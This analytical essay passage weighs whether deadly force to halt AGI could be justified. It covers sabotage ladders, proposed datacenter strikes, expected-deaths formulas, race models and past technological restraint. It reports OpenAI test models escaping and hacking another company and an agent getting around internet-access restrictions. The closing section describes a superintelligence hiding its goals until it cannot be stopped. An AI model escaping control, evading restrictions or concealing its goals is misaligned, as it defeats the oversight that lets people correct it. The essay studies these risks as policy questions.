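Some strategists think that states will attack each other's AI projects whether or not anyone makes a law about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have strong reason to sabotage the project, and if every country expects sabotage, none will try to build superintelligence.

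The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions against an AI project. States could spy on the project, use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil its training runs, disable its cooling or power with open cyberattacks, launch missiles, and finally enter a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks on datacenters "likely unnecessary". They mostly describe what they expect states to do, but they also advise governments to improve their ability to sabotage projects by cyberattack. To limit the damage, they want countries to make the ladder clear to each other and to build large datacenters far from cities.

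They agree with Yudkowsky that a voluntary halt would fail, because states would break any treaty not backed by force. But the draft treaty would define prohibited projects in advance and apply the same rule to everyone, whereas their system would let any rival attack a project it found unacceptably risky. Much of the sabotage would also be secret, and a country can't avoid force by following the rules if it doesn't know what they are or who is attacking it.

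The analogy with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, but here countries threaten to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, in peacetime, perhaps because of a mistaken report. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might mistake a failure for sabotage and retaliate. Renic discusses a principle for limited uses of force that may apply here. It discourages any strike likely to escalate into open war, because nobody can predict or control the effects of such a war. On that principle, covert sabotage would be easier to defend than a missile strike, but only if the victim's response also stayed limited.

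Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also worry about an all-out race, but *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* recommends making the AI industry more resilient so that conflict is less tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacenters to remain vulnerable, and warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. Both sides draw on the Cold War, when submarines that could survive a first strike made deterrence more stable and missile defences threatened to undermine it. It is not obvious whether a fortified datacenter would be more like the submarines or the missile defences.

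### Strikes to stop a rival

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on competition between the United States and China over AGI. The report says at the outset that it does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* nevertheless said that the report treats AGI as inevitable, and its headline made bombing sound like the report's main recommendation.

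The passages that news outlets quote from the report are more cautious. Its author, Jacob Stokes, lists options for a country that has fallen behind, including sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. He calls missiles and bombs the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian article *Съветник на Обама*, he also writes that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed, but doesn't examine how China would probably respond. That is a serious omission, since the response would determine most of the death toll.

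At an online event, Stokes urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to study situations in which the United States might want to disrupt China's work on AGI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Planning for an attack does not mean favouring one, and a government that studied the question might well decide against it. But other governments also read such plans. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the idea indistinguishable from terrorism and warned of war between two nuclear powers.

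A strike to stop China from getting AGI first would also have a much weaker justification than the one Yudkowsky describes. He wants to stop everyone, including the United States, from building something he expects to kill them all. A country that bombs its rival's datacenters and keeps its own is protecting its lead, and Walzer rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American datacenters. If fear of a rival's AGI were enough to justify a strike, China would be justified too, and each country would have a right to attack the other, as Luban warned.

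## How the expected number of lives saved is worked out

To apply the proportionality test, a government would have to compare the deaths a halt might cause with the deaths it might prevent. Nobody can count prevented deaths directly, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The usual method is to estimate the deaths in each possible outcome, multiply them by that outcome's probability, and add up the results. The expected number of lives saved is the total without a halt minus the total with one. This calculation shows which beliefs produce Yudkowsky's answer and how much the answer changes without them.

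### The formula

Let N be the number of people alive and D the number of deaths the halt causes. Without a halt, a₀ is the chance that someone builds AGI, and e₀ is the chance that AGI, once built, kills everyone. With the halt, these chances become a₁ and e₁.

Expected deaths without a halt are a₀ × e₀ × N. With the halt, D people die, and the remaining N − D people still face whatever risk from AGI is left, so expected deaths are D + a₁ × e₁ × (N − D). The two totals are equal when

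D = N(a₀e₀ − a₁e₁) / (1 − a₁e₁).

This is the break-even number of deaths. A halt saves lives in expectation only if it kills fewer people than this. The numerator is the population multiplied by the fall in the overall risk of extinction. The denominator makes the result somewhat larger, because AI might have killed some of the halt's victims even with the halt in place.

D is also uncertain, so we use its average. An airstrike with a one in twenty chance of starting a war that kills a billion people counts as 50 million deaths. Using the average fails if the war would also change the risk from AI. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would kill many people but also make AGI less likely, so a careful planner would work out the totals for war and peace separately.

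D should include only deaths that would not have happened without the halt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that systems close to AGI might raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. If a halt prevented such a war, the lives saved would count in its favour.

### Four cases

The table applies the formula to a population of 8.2 billion. The probabilities are only illustrations.

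| Case | Chance of AGI, without and with the halt | Chance that AGI kills everyone, without and with the halt | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction, perfect halt | 100%, 0% | 100%, does not arise | 8.2 billion |
| AGI becomes less likely | 50%, 25% | 10%, 10% | 210 million |
| AGI comes later but is no safer | 100%, 100% | 10%, 10% | 0 |
| AGI comes later and is safer | 100%, 100% | 10%, 5% | 430 million |

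Without the halt, the overall risk of extinction is 5% (half of 10%), which means 410 million expected deaths. When the halt makes AGI less likely, the risk falls to 2.5%. If the halt kills 210 million people, the remaining 7.99 billion face that 2.5% risk, which adds 200 million expected deaths and brings the total back to 410 million.

Replacing certainty with these milder assumptions reduces the acceptable number of deaths by a factor of about forty, to 210 million. That is still several times the death toll of the Second World War, and many people who think a 10% risk of extinction is plausible would be horrified by a policy that killed so many. The formula leaves a case for a deadly halt, but that case depends on estimates that people can dispute.

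### How the two assumptions combine

Yudkowsky's reply follows from setting both probabilities at 100%. The sum then favours any halt that leaves somebody alive.

If everyone will otherwise die, the break-even number is the whole population, even for a halt that will probably fail. Suppose the halt has only a 1% chance of preventing AGI. The overall risk falls from 100% to 99%, and the formula gives 1% divided by 1%, or 100% of the population. The people killed by the halt would have died anyway, so any chance of survival for the rest is a gain. Even a slight chance of surviving without the halt makes the number much smaller. If the halt lowers the risk from 99% to 98%, the break-even number is half the population. If it lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, the number is about 90 million.

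The next table shows the results for people who doubt both assumptions equally. The halt does not change how dangerous AGI would be if someone built it.

| Chance of AGI without a halt, and chance that it kills everyone | Halt certain to prevent AGI | Halt that halves the chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% each | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 90% each | 6.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 50% each | 2.1 billion | 1.2 billion |
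| 10% each | 82 million | 41 million |

Because the probabilities are multiplied, certainty about one assumption can't make up for serious doubt about the other. If someone is sure that AGI would kill everyone but sees only a 10% chance that anybody will build it, their break-even number should be at most 820 million. If they are sure that AGI will be built but see a 1% risk of extinction, it should be at most 82 million.

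A single figure for the risk from AI can be ambiguous. "Ten percent" might mean the chance of extinction if AGI is built, or the overall chance, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds it. If AGI has an even chance of being built, confusing the two makes the estimate of expected deaths wrong by a factor of two.

### When a delay saves lives

Most proposals for limiting AI expect the limits to end, partly because a permanent ban would forgo AI's benefits, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. If developers build AGI after the limits end, a₁ is eventually as high as a₀. A temporary halt can then save lives only by making AGI safer. If the risk is 10% today and still 10% in thirty years, the halt saves nobody by this count, and the break-even number is zero.

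This seems too harsh, since most people would be glad of another thirty years before facing such a risk. The formula misses this because it counts deaths and ignores when they happen. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post, counts days of life instead. It rounds the population up to ten billion and assumes a 10% chance of extinction, so each day of delay is worth a billion days of life. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive now with that risk, and that people who survive it have 40 years left. Ignoring other deaths in the meantime, a ten-year delay raises average remaining life from 36 to 37 years. A halt of that length could kill one person in 37, about 220 million people, before more years were lost than gained.

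The result depends on AGI bringing no medical benefits. If a successful AGI would have saved all of the roughly 170,000 people who die each day, a day's delay has a 90% chance of leading to their deaths. If they would have lived for about another 15 years, those lost years cancel the gain from the delay. Counting time instead of lives therefore strengthens the case for a halt if AGI would do little for medicine, but may weaken it if AGI would do a great deal.

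Whether a delay makes AGI safer depends on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In the model, some of the risk of catastrophe comes from having a powerful system in the world, and grows each month the system is there. The rest comes from each step to a stronger system, however slowly developers take it. Slower development therefore increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety research reduces both. If the research achieves nothing, rules that stretch the period from 18 months to 30 raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The break-even number for these rules is then negative, which means they would increase expected deaths even if enforcing them killed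 nobody.

In the same model, however, a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But the model assumes that going through a stage faster does not make it more dangerous. If haste causes mistakes, the pause could do harm.

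The possible gain is much larger if safety research works. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A system of outside assessors and government limits on risk would reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats the figures as judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If every catastrophe killed everyone, the break-even number would be about 4.8 billion. But Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill every human. If loss of control killed a tenth of people on average, the number would be about 300 million.

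The risk of a global catastrophe also depends on who pauses. With an 18-month development period, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the risk at 6.7% if both sides pause for 24 months. If only the leader pauses, its rival overtakes it after a year, and the risk is 29%. This difference is a reason to prefer a treaty to pausing alone, but it is also a reason someone might accept deaths to make a rival comply.

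### Lives that AGI would have saved

The formula also leaves out people whom a successful AGI would have saved. In the earlier example, a halt cuts the chance of AGI from 50% to 25%, and AGI has a 10% risk of causing extinction if it arrives. The halt therefore lowers the chance of a successful AGI from 45% to 22.5%. If a successful AGI would cure diseases that would otherwise kill a billion people alive today, the halt loses an expected 225 million lives (22.5% of a billion) and saves an expected 205 million by lowering the risk of extinction. That is a net loss of about 20 million lives before counting any deaths from enforcement, so no such deaths are justified.

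This estimate slightly overstates the halt's benefit, because about 25 million of the 205 million expected lives saved belong to people who would then die of the uncured diseases. The net loss is closer to 45 million. If the halt changes only the chance of AGI, it saves lives on balance only when the risk that AGI causes extinction is above about 12% (one billion divided by 8.2 billion). Making the halt more effective doesn't change this threshold, because preventing AGI more reliably also prevents its cures more reliably, so below 12% a more effective halt increases the net loss of life.

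Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Bostrom's model of life expectancy can justify far larger risks.

A delay that makes AGI safer is more likely to save lives overall, because it postpones the cures without making them less likely. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive and a delay cuts the risk that it kills everyone from 10% to 5%. The delay would save about 410 million lives in expectation. But if AGI would have prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths that now happen each year, a delay of more than about seven years would lose more lives than it saved. If AGI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the delay could last for decades. People who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree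 about a halt if they expect different medical benefits from AGI.

### Future people and the risk of war

Counting future people makes the forgone cures look trivial. In the example with a billion patients, the halt lowers the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. With Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, that is worth 12.5 trillion expected lives, compared with 225 million forgone. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes the same reasoning with a future population of 10²³ people. With that many people, removing a one in ten trillion chance of extinction is worth ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive. The essay rejects this reasoning. One understandable reason to do so is that it gives living people very little protection, since removing a risk too small to measure could outweigh all their lives.

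*Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares superintelligence in 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. Its author values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars, and assumes that the delay raises the chance of that outcome from 50% to 70% but that deaths and suffering during the extra 66 years reduce that value by 1%. The expected value is then about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars without the delay and 7 × 10²⁵ with it. The author doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would favour going ahead without the delay.

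That is true only if the delay makes AI safer. With a future this valuable, raising the chance of success by half a percentage point is enough to justify the delay, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that safety would improve. If the delay pushed the work into secret military laboratories and lowered the chance of success to 45%, the same calculation would weigh strongly against delaying. A commenter also objected that the calculation ignores the chance of civilisation collapsing for other reasons during the delay. If that chance is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would have removed it, it comes to about 6% over 66 years, which would outweigh a two-point gain in the chance of success but not a 20-point gain.

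A halt can also endanger future people. Suppose the halt that lowers the risk of extinction by AI from 5% to 2.5% has a 3% chance of causing a war that ends humanity. In the other 97% of cases, there is still a 2.5% chance of extinction by AI, so the total risk is about 5.4%. This is higher than the 5% risk without the halt, so counting 500 trillion future people makes the halt look worse. The largest acceptable risk of extinction by war is about 2.6%, and the break-even number of 210 million is also about 2.6% of the population.

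The 3% is an assumption and may be far too high, though a war from which civilisation never recovered would be nearly as bad for the long future. The same 3% would matter much less if the halt did more good. In the calculation for 2100, it would lower the chance of success from 70% to about 68%, which is still far above 50%.

### The number killed for each life saved

A halt that kills exactly the break-even number saves no lives on balance, so a utilitarian would be indifferent to it and would probably want a wide margin for error before ordering a halt. Anyone who accepts side constraints will want further justification, even if the margin is wide.

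The limit on deaths falls quickly if each killing must save more than one life. In the case where AGI becomes less likely, the fall in risk saves an expected 205 million lives if we ignore the forgone cures. Requiring five lives saved for each person killed, a ratio too low to justify the surgeon's killing, would allow at most 41 million deaths. Requiring a thousand would allow about 205,000. That might be enough for a campaign of airstrikes on datacenters, but even the smallest nuclear war in the famine models would directly kill more than a hundred times as many people.

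## Whether AGI would arrive anyway, with or without a halt

People who call AGI inevitable can mean two different things. Some mean that companies or states will build it unless someone intervenes, as Yudkowsky assumes in his reply. Others mean that someone will build it whatever anyone does, because a ban would only move the work elsewhere. A deadly halt would have a purpose only if the first group is right, because if the second is right, people would die and AGI would still arrive, only later.

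A defender of deadly measures therefore has to believe that AGI is coming, that force can stop it, and that nothing gentler would work as well. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive if nobody does anything, and that it has an even chance of killing everyone if it arrives. Peaceful measures would cut the chance that it arrives to 60%, and adding force would cut it to 40%. The forceful halt would then break even at about 3.1 billion deaths compared with doing nothing, but at about one billion compared with the peaceful measures. If the peaceful measures worked as well as force, the break-even number would be zero.

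It is hard to argue that force would prevent AGI where peaceful measures would not, because many reasons for expecting peaceful measures to fail are also reasons for expecting force to fail. If AGI takes only clever ideas and a few ordinary computers, neither treaties nor airstrikes will stop it. If it takes huge datacenters, which governments build because they fear each other, inspections might reassure them and make force unnecessary. Force makes the difference only when a government refuses to be persuaded or reassured and others can still find its datacenters and stop the work.

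### Competition and replacement

The usual argument that AGI would arrive anyway is that competition keeps any one company or country from stopping alone. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commented that it is in the interest of each company and country to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off going slower (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*).

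Anyone who stops can expect others to take their place. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought the race would happen without him. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

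This argument works for one person or company, but not for all of them at once. If every developer carries on only because the others would, they could all stop together and nobody would replace them. By carrying on because he believes he is replaceable, Musk also gives his rivals another competitor to worry about, which helps make his belief true. Even when a developer would be replaced, replacement takes time. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, suspects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. She calls this a bad mental habit, though she admits that her diagnosis may be unfair.

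### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by about twenty years. In July 2026, the typical prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Part of the gap comes from how AGI is defined. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said recent progress suggests its median expert is too cautious.

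Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which is likely but not certain. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

The 80% forecast also takes into account that governments may intervene, whereas a defender of a halt needs the probability that AGI would arrive if nobody did. Someone who is sure that AGI would arrive by 2100 without interference, but who sees a one in five chance that governments will stop it, would answer 80%. A forecast of 60% might come from someone who doubts that AGI is possible, which is a reason to think a halt unnecessary, or from someone who has great faith in treaties, which is a reason to think a peaceful halt would work.

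The date of AGI's arrival matters too. If AGI is four years away, there may be no time to negotiate a treaty. If it arrives in 2050, safety researchers will have had most of the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought they might need, and diplomats will have had the same amount of time to find an alternative to airstrikes.

### Whether it is really a race

Grace questions the assumption that rivals have to race. She describes a game in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can spend one unit to build a weapon. If only one player builds it, that player takes everything the other owns. This is an arms race, and building is the better choice whatever the other player does. She then supposes that building might also destroy everything both players have. The table shows what one player can expect to gain or lose.

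| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | You both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If AGI is certain to cause destruction, building it is always a mistake. Grace calls this a suicide race. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both would hold back if each could trust the other to do so.

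With these numbers, a player who trusts the other to hold back should still build if the risk is below 45%. The median AI researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of human extinction at only 5 to 10%. At that risk the game looks like a plain arms race, but it counts the destruction of everything as no worse than losing to a rival. If destruction is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%, and many researchers would then have a selfish reason to hold back, provided that their rivals did too. If the rival is certain to build, building is still the better choice at any risk below 90%, however bad destruction is. The players mostly lack a reliable way to know what the other is doing, which inspectors can sometimes provide.

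Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, AGI with no safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the opponent. In her model, the best choice is still to work only on safety and let the opponent win the race, because this makes the opponent's AGI safer. She claims only that the models are better than the intuition that everyone must race, not that they are good.

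If Grace is right, Yudkowsky's first assumption, that AGI would be fatal, makes his second, that someone would build it without a halt, less likely. Companies and states race largely because they doubt that AGI will kill them. As Grace points out, the world avoids eating sand without any treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If governments saw convincing evidence that AGI would be fatal, they would lose much of their motive to build it. Both assumptions can still be true if the danger is real but hard to prove, or if some governments ignore good evidence. A few people with very unusual values might also build AGI knowing that it would be fatal.

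### Technologies that societies gave up

People have delayed or abandoned many valuable technologies. Grace's list includes human cloning, genetically modified food, and vaccines against strep A. American regulators kept the strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries have also held back from genetically modifying humans, even though they have no formal agreement to do so. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

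Her research group, AI Impacts, has studied a few cases in detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), on nuclear power, shows how much ordinary politics can hold back a technology. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, because regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction. No American reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 was finished. The study estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and shutting half of them led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

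So democracies have accepted thousands of deaths a year to avoid a technology they feared, even though in this case the fear was probably exaggerated. AI Impacts (2023) found something similar in medicine. In vaccine challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to get faster results. Regulators and ethics committees were slow to allow these trials for covid, and the delay may have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths or more. This is some evidence against the view that voters would never tolerate losing the medical benefits of AI to a halt.

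But each country made its own decision about nuclear power. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from it, and China and India are building many more reactors. Italy can do without reactors whatever France does, but an Italian ban on AGI would not protect Italy if France built one that escaped control. Nuclear restraint may also be weakening because of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which opposes new reactors, says their supporters want them for datacenters and are using competition with China to justify looser safety standards.

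Geoengineering is a closer comparison, because one country acting alone could change the climate for everyone. AI Impacts studied a form in which aircraft would spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Its case study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit by mid-century at roughly a thousand times as much. No country has tried it. Even publishing papers on the subject was taboo until 2006, when an editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than fifty by 2009.

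Scientists still struggled to test the idea outdoors. In March 2024, Harvard University announced the end of its planned experiment, which would have been the first to release particles in the stratosphere for geoengineering, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). Scientific American attributed the experiment's failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. A few small groups had blocked a technology that AI Impacts values at trillions of dollars a year. This restraint may not last either, since Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of the technology, reports that public funding grew sharply in 2025, led by a £57 million British programme.

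These cases are good evidence that technologies can stay unbuilt for decades without military attacks, but weaker evidence that AGI will. AI Impacts looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its studies can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with its rivals, so it has little reason to hurry. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives uncertainty about who would have profited as the main reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. The same essay put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

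The essay gives two further reasons for caution. A taboo works best before many people have built careers on a technology, and it is too late for that with AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but a datacenter that trains a dangerous AI may look just like one that updates a search engine.

### Restraint without force in 2026

AI developers showed some restraint in 2026, mostly after their own systems had gone wrong. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

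The statement didn't call for an immediate slowdown or compel anyone to slow down. Support for a slowdown was also weaker than the number of signatories suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Still, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Leading competitors were saying publicly that they might want to slow down together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only force could make them.

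Some companies also paused work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a critical cybersecurity risk. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access in late September, OpenAI paused nearly all training and testing of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped a release planned for October.

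That was a real sacrifice, but the rest of the industry didn't stop. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days before the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a few days after it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

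On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would match this. Neither promise slows development by itself, because evaluators who find a problem can't make a company wait.

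Governments have done less to slow AI than the companies have. After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. These talks might eventually lead to a treaty, but they don't limit training runs. On 29 September six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026).

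All this restraint was temporary or partial, as supporters of the inevitability assumption can fairly point out. Voluntary pauses have delayed particular models while competitors have kept moving. But this doesn't show that peaceful restraint fails, because governments have barely tried its stronger forms. No leading AI power has yet set a binding limit on the pace of development and sent inspectors to enforce it. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September.

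The need for persuasion also narrows the case for bombing. Any alliance able to bomb datacenters would have to include powerful governments already convinced of the danger. If those governments were the United States and China, they could stop nearly all the leading developers with ordinary laws, without killing anyone. They would need force only against the few countries that still refused, and by Scher and colleagues' estimate they would have a couple of years to try every other option first.

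### What the Osirak strike achieved

Yudkowsky cites Israel's airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking a country that refuses to halt. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The attack killed eleven people and didn't start a wider war, although Iraq was already fighting Iran and had little capacity to fight another enemy.

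Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including Israel's ally the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to international inspection. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel didn't comply. An alliance that bombed a datacenter might also face only diplomatic consequences. But to keep Iraq from trying again, Israel would have needed help from some of the countries that condemned it.

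Iraq did try again. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons programme before the strike. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. It also pushed his scientists to enrich uranium, a slower and harder way to make a bomb than producing plutonium in a reactor. A decade later, despite much waste and mismanagement, they were close to succeeding. War and UN inspections stopped them in 1991, and the inspectors found a far larger programme than Western governments had known about.

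Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb sooner or later, and that without the attack he might have had one when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule this out, since it depends on what he would have done with an intact reactor. The strike may have gained time and still increased the danger in the long run. The programme continued after the strike until a war and then years of inspections ended it.

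A country that lost a datacenter could react in the same way. A replacement would be harder to hide than Iraq's uranium work was, because a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies make. But the country could spread smaller clusters over many sites and assign its best researchers to methods that need less computing power. This would be slower than rebuilding a large cluster, but harder to stop by bombing.

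### How long a ban could last

Better training methods are the main threat to any ban that works by limiting chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would require, but suppose that training one with today's methods would take 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute. If the halving continued at the same rate, the requirement would fall below the limit after ten halvings, in less than seven years.

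Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, as Yudkowsky proposed. But the draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, and those chips could perform roughly 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, a fifth of the limit. Lowering the limit to that level would gain only about another year and a half, unless governments also took chips from small owners.

For this reason Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make AI training more efficient. If a ban cut the rate of progress to a quarter, the seven years in the example would become about 27, so most of a long halt's duration would come from controlling research rather than chips. A ban on research is much harder to enforce with weapons than a limit on chips. The draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to reveal forbidden work, and someone who knows a good idea can take it across a border. Existing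 AI systems, which the treaty would leave in use, might also help with the forbidden research. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

Scher and colleagues accept that new methods could weaken their treaty and warn that it will become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the same institute, therefore want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology for stopping dangerous AI work on demand. Someone who isn't yet convinced that a halt is necessary could still support this, much as many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

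They think the halt might have to last for decades. If the ban broke down after seven years and safety research needed thirty, the people who died to enforce it would have gained everyone else a delay and some progress on safety, which might be worth something but far less than the survival of humanity.

Further force would also have to become unnecessary during the delay. Suppose that each airstrike delays a determined country by three years and has a one in twenty chance of starting a nuclear war, as in the earlier example. Thirty years of delay would then take ten strikes, with a 40% chance of at least one war. If the country accepted permanent inspections after the first strike, the risk of war might stay close to 5%.

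## Whether AGI would kill everyone

Delaying AGI by thirty years would not justify a nuclear war if AGI was never going to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because people disagree so much about what AGI means. They don't think any existing system could kill everyone.

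### From unreadable numbers to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but to make a language model they arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure. A fairly simple procedure then adjusts the numbers for months while the model processes trillions of words. The result works, but nobody can read the numbers and say how the model will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI made this way as "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

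They next argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. A chess program defends its queen because that helps it win, and it needs no feelings to do this. But training rewards what an AI does, and engineers can't see which goal produced the behaviour. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet it left us with a craving for ice cream, which we can now satisfy at a supermarket at the expense of our health. An AI that learned to be helpful in training might likewise have picked up a goal that would make it act quite differently once it has more power.

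Developers can correct a chatbot that behaves badly, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would get a second chance with a superintelligence. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A superintelligence's real goals might likewise appear only once it was too powerful to stop. It would also have a reason to hide those goals until then, because people would change them if they found out.

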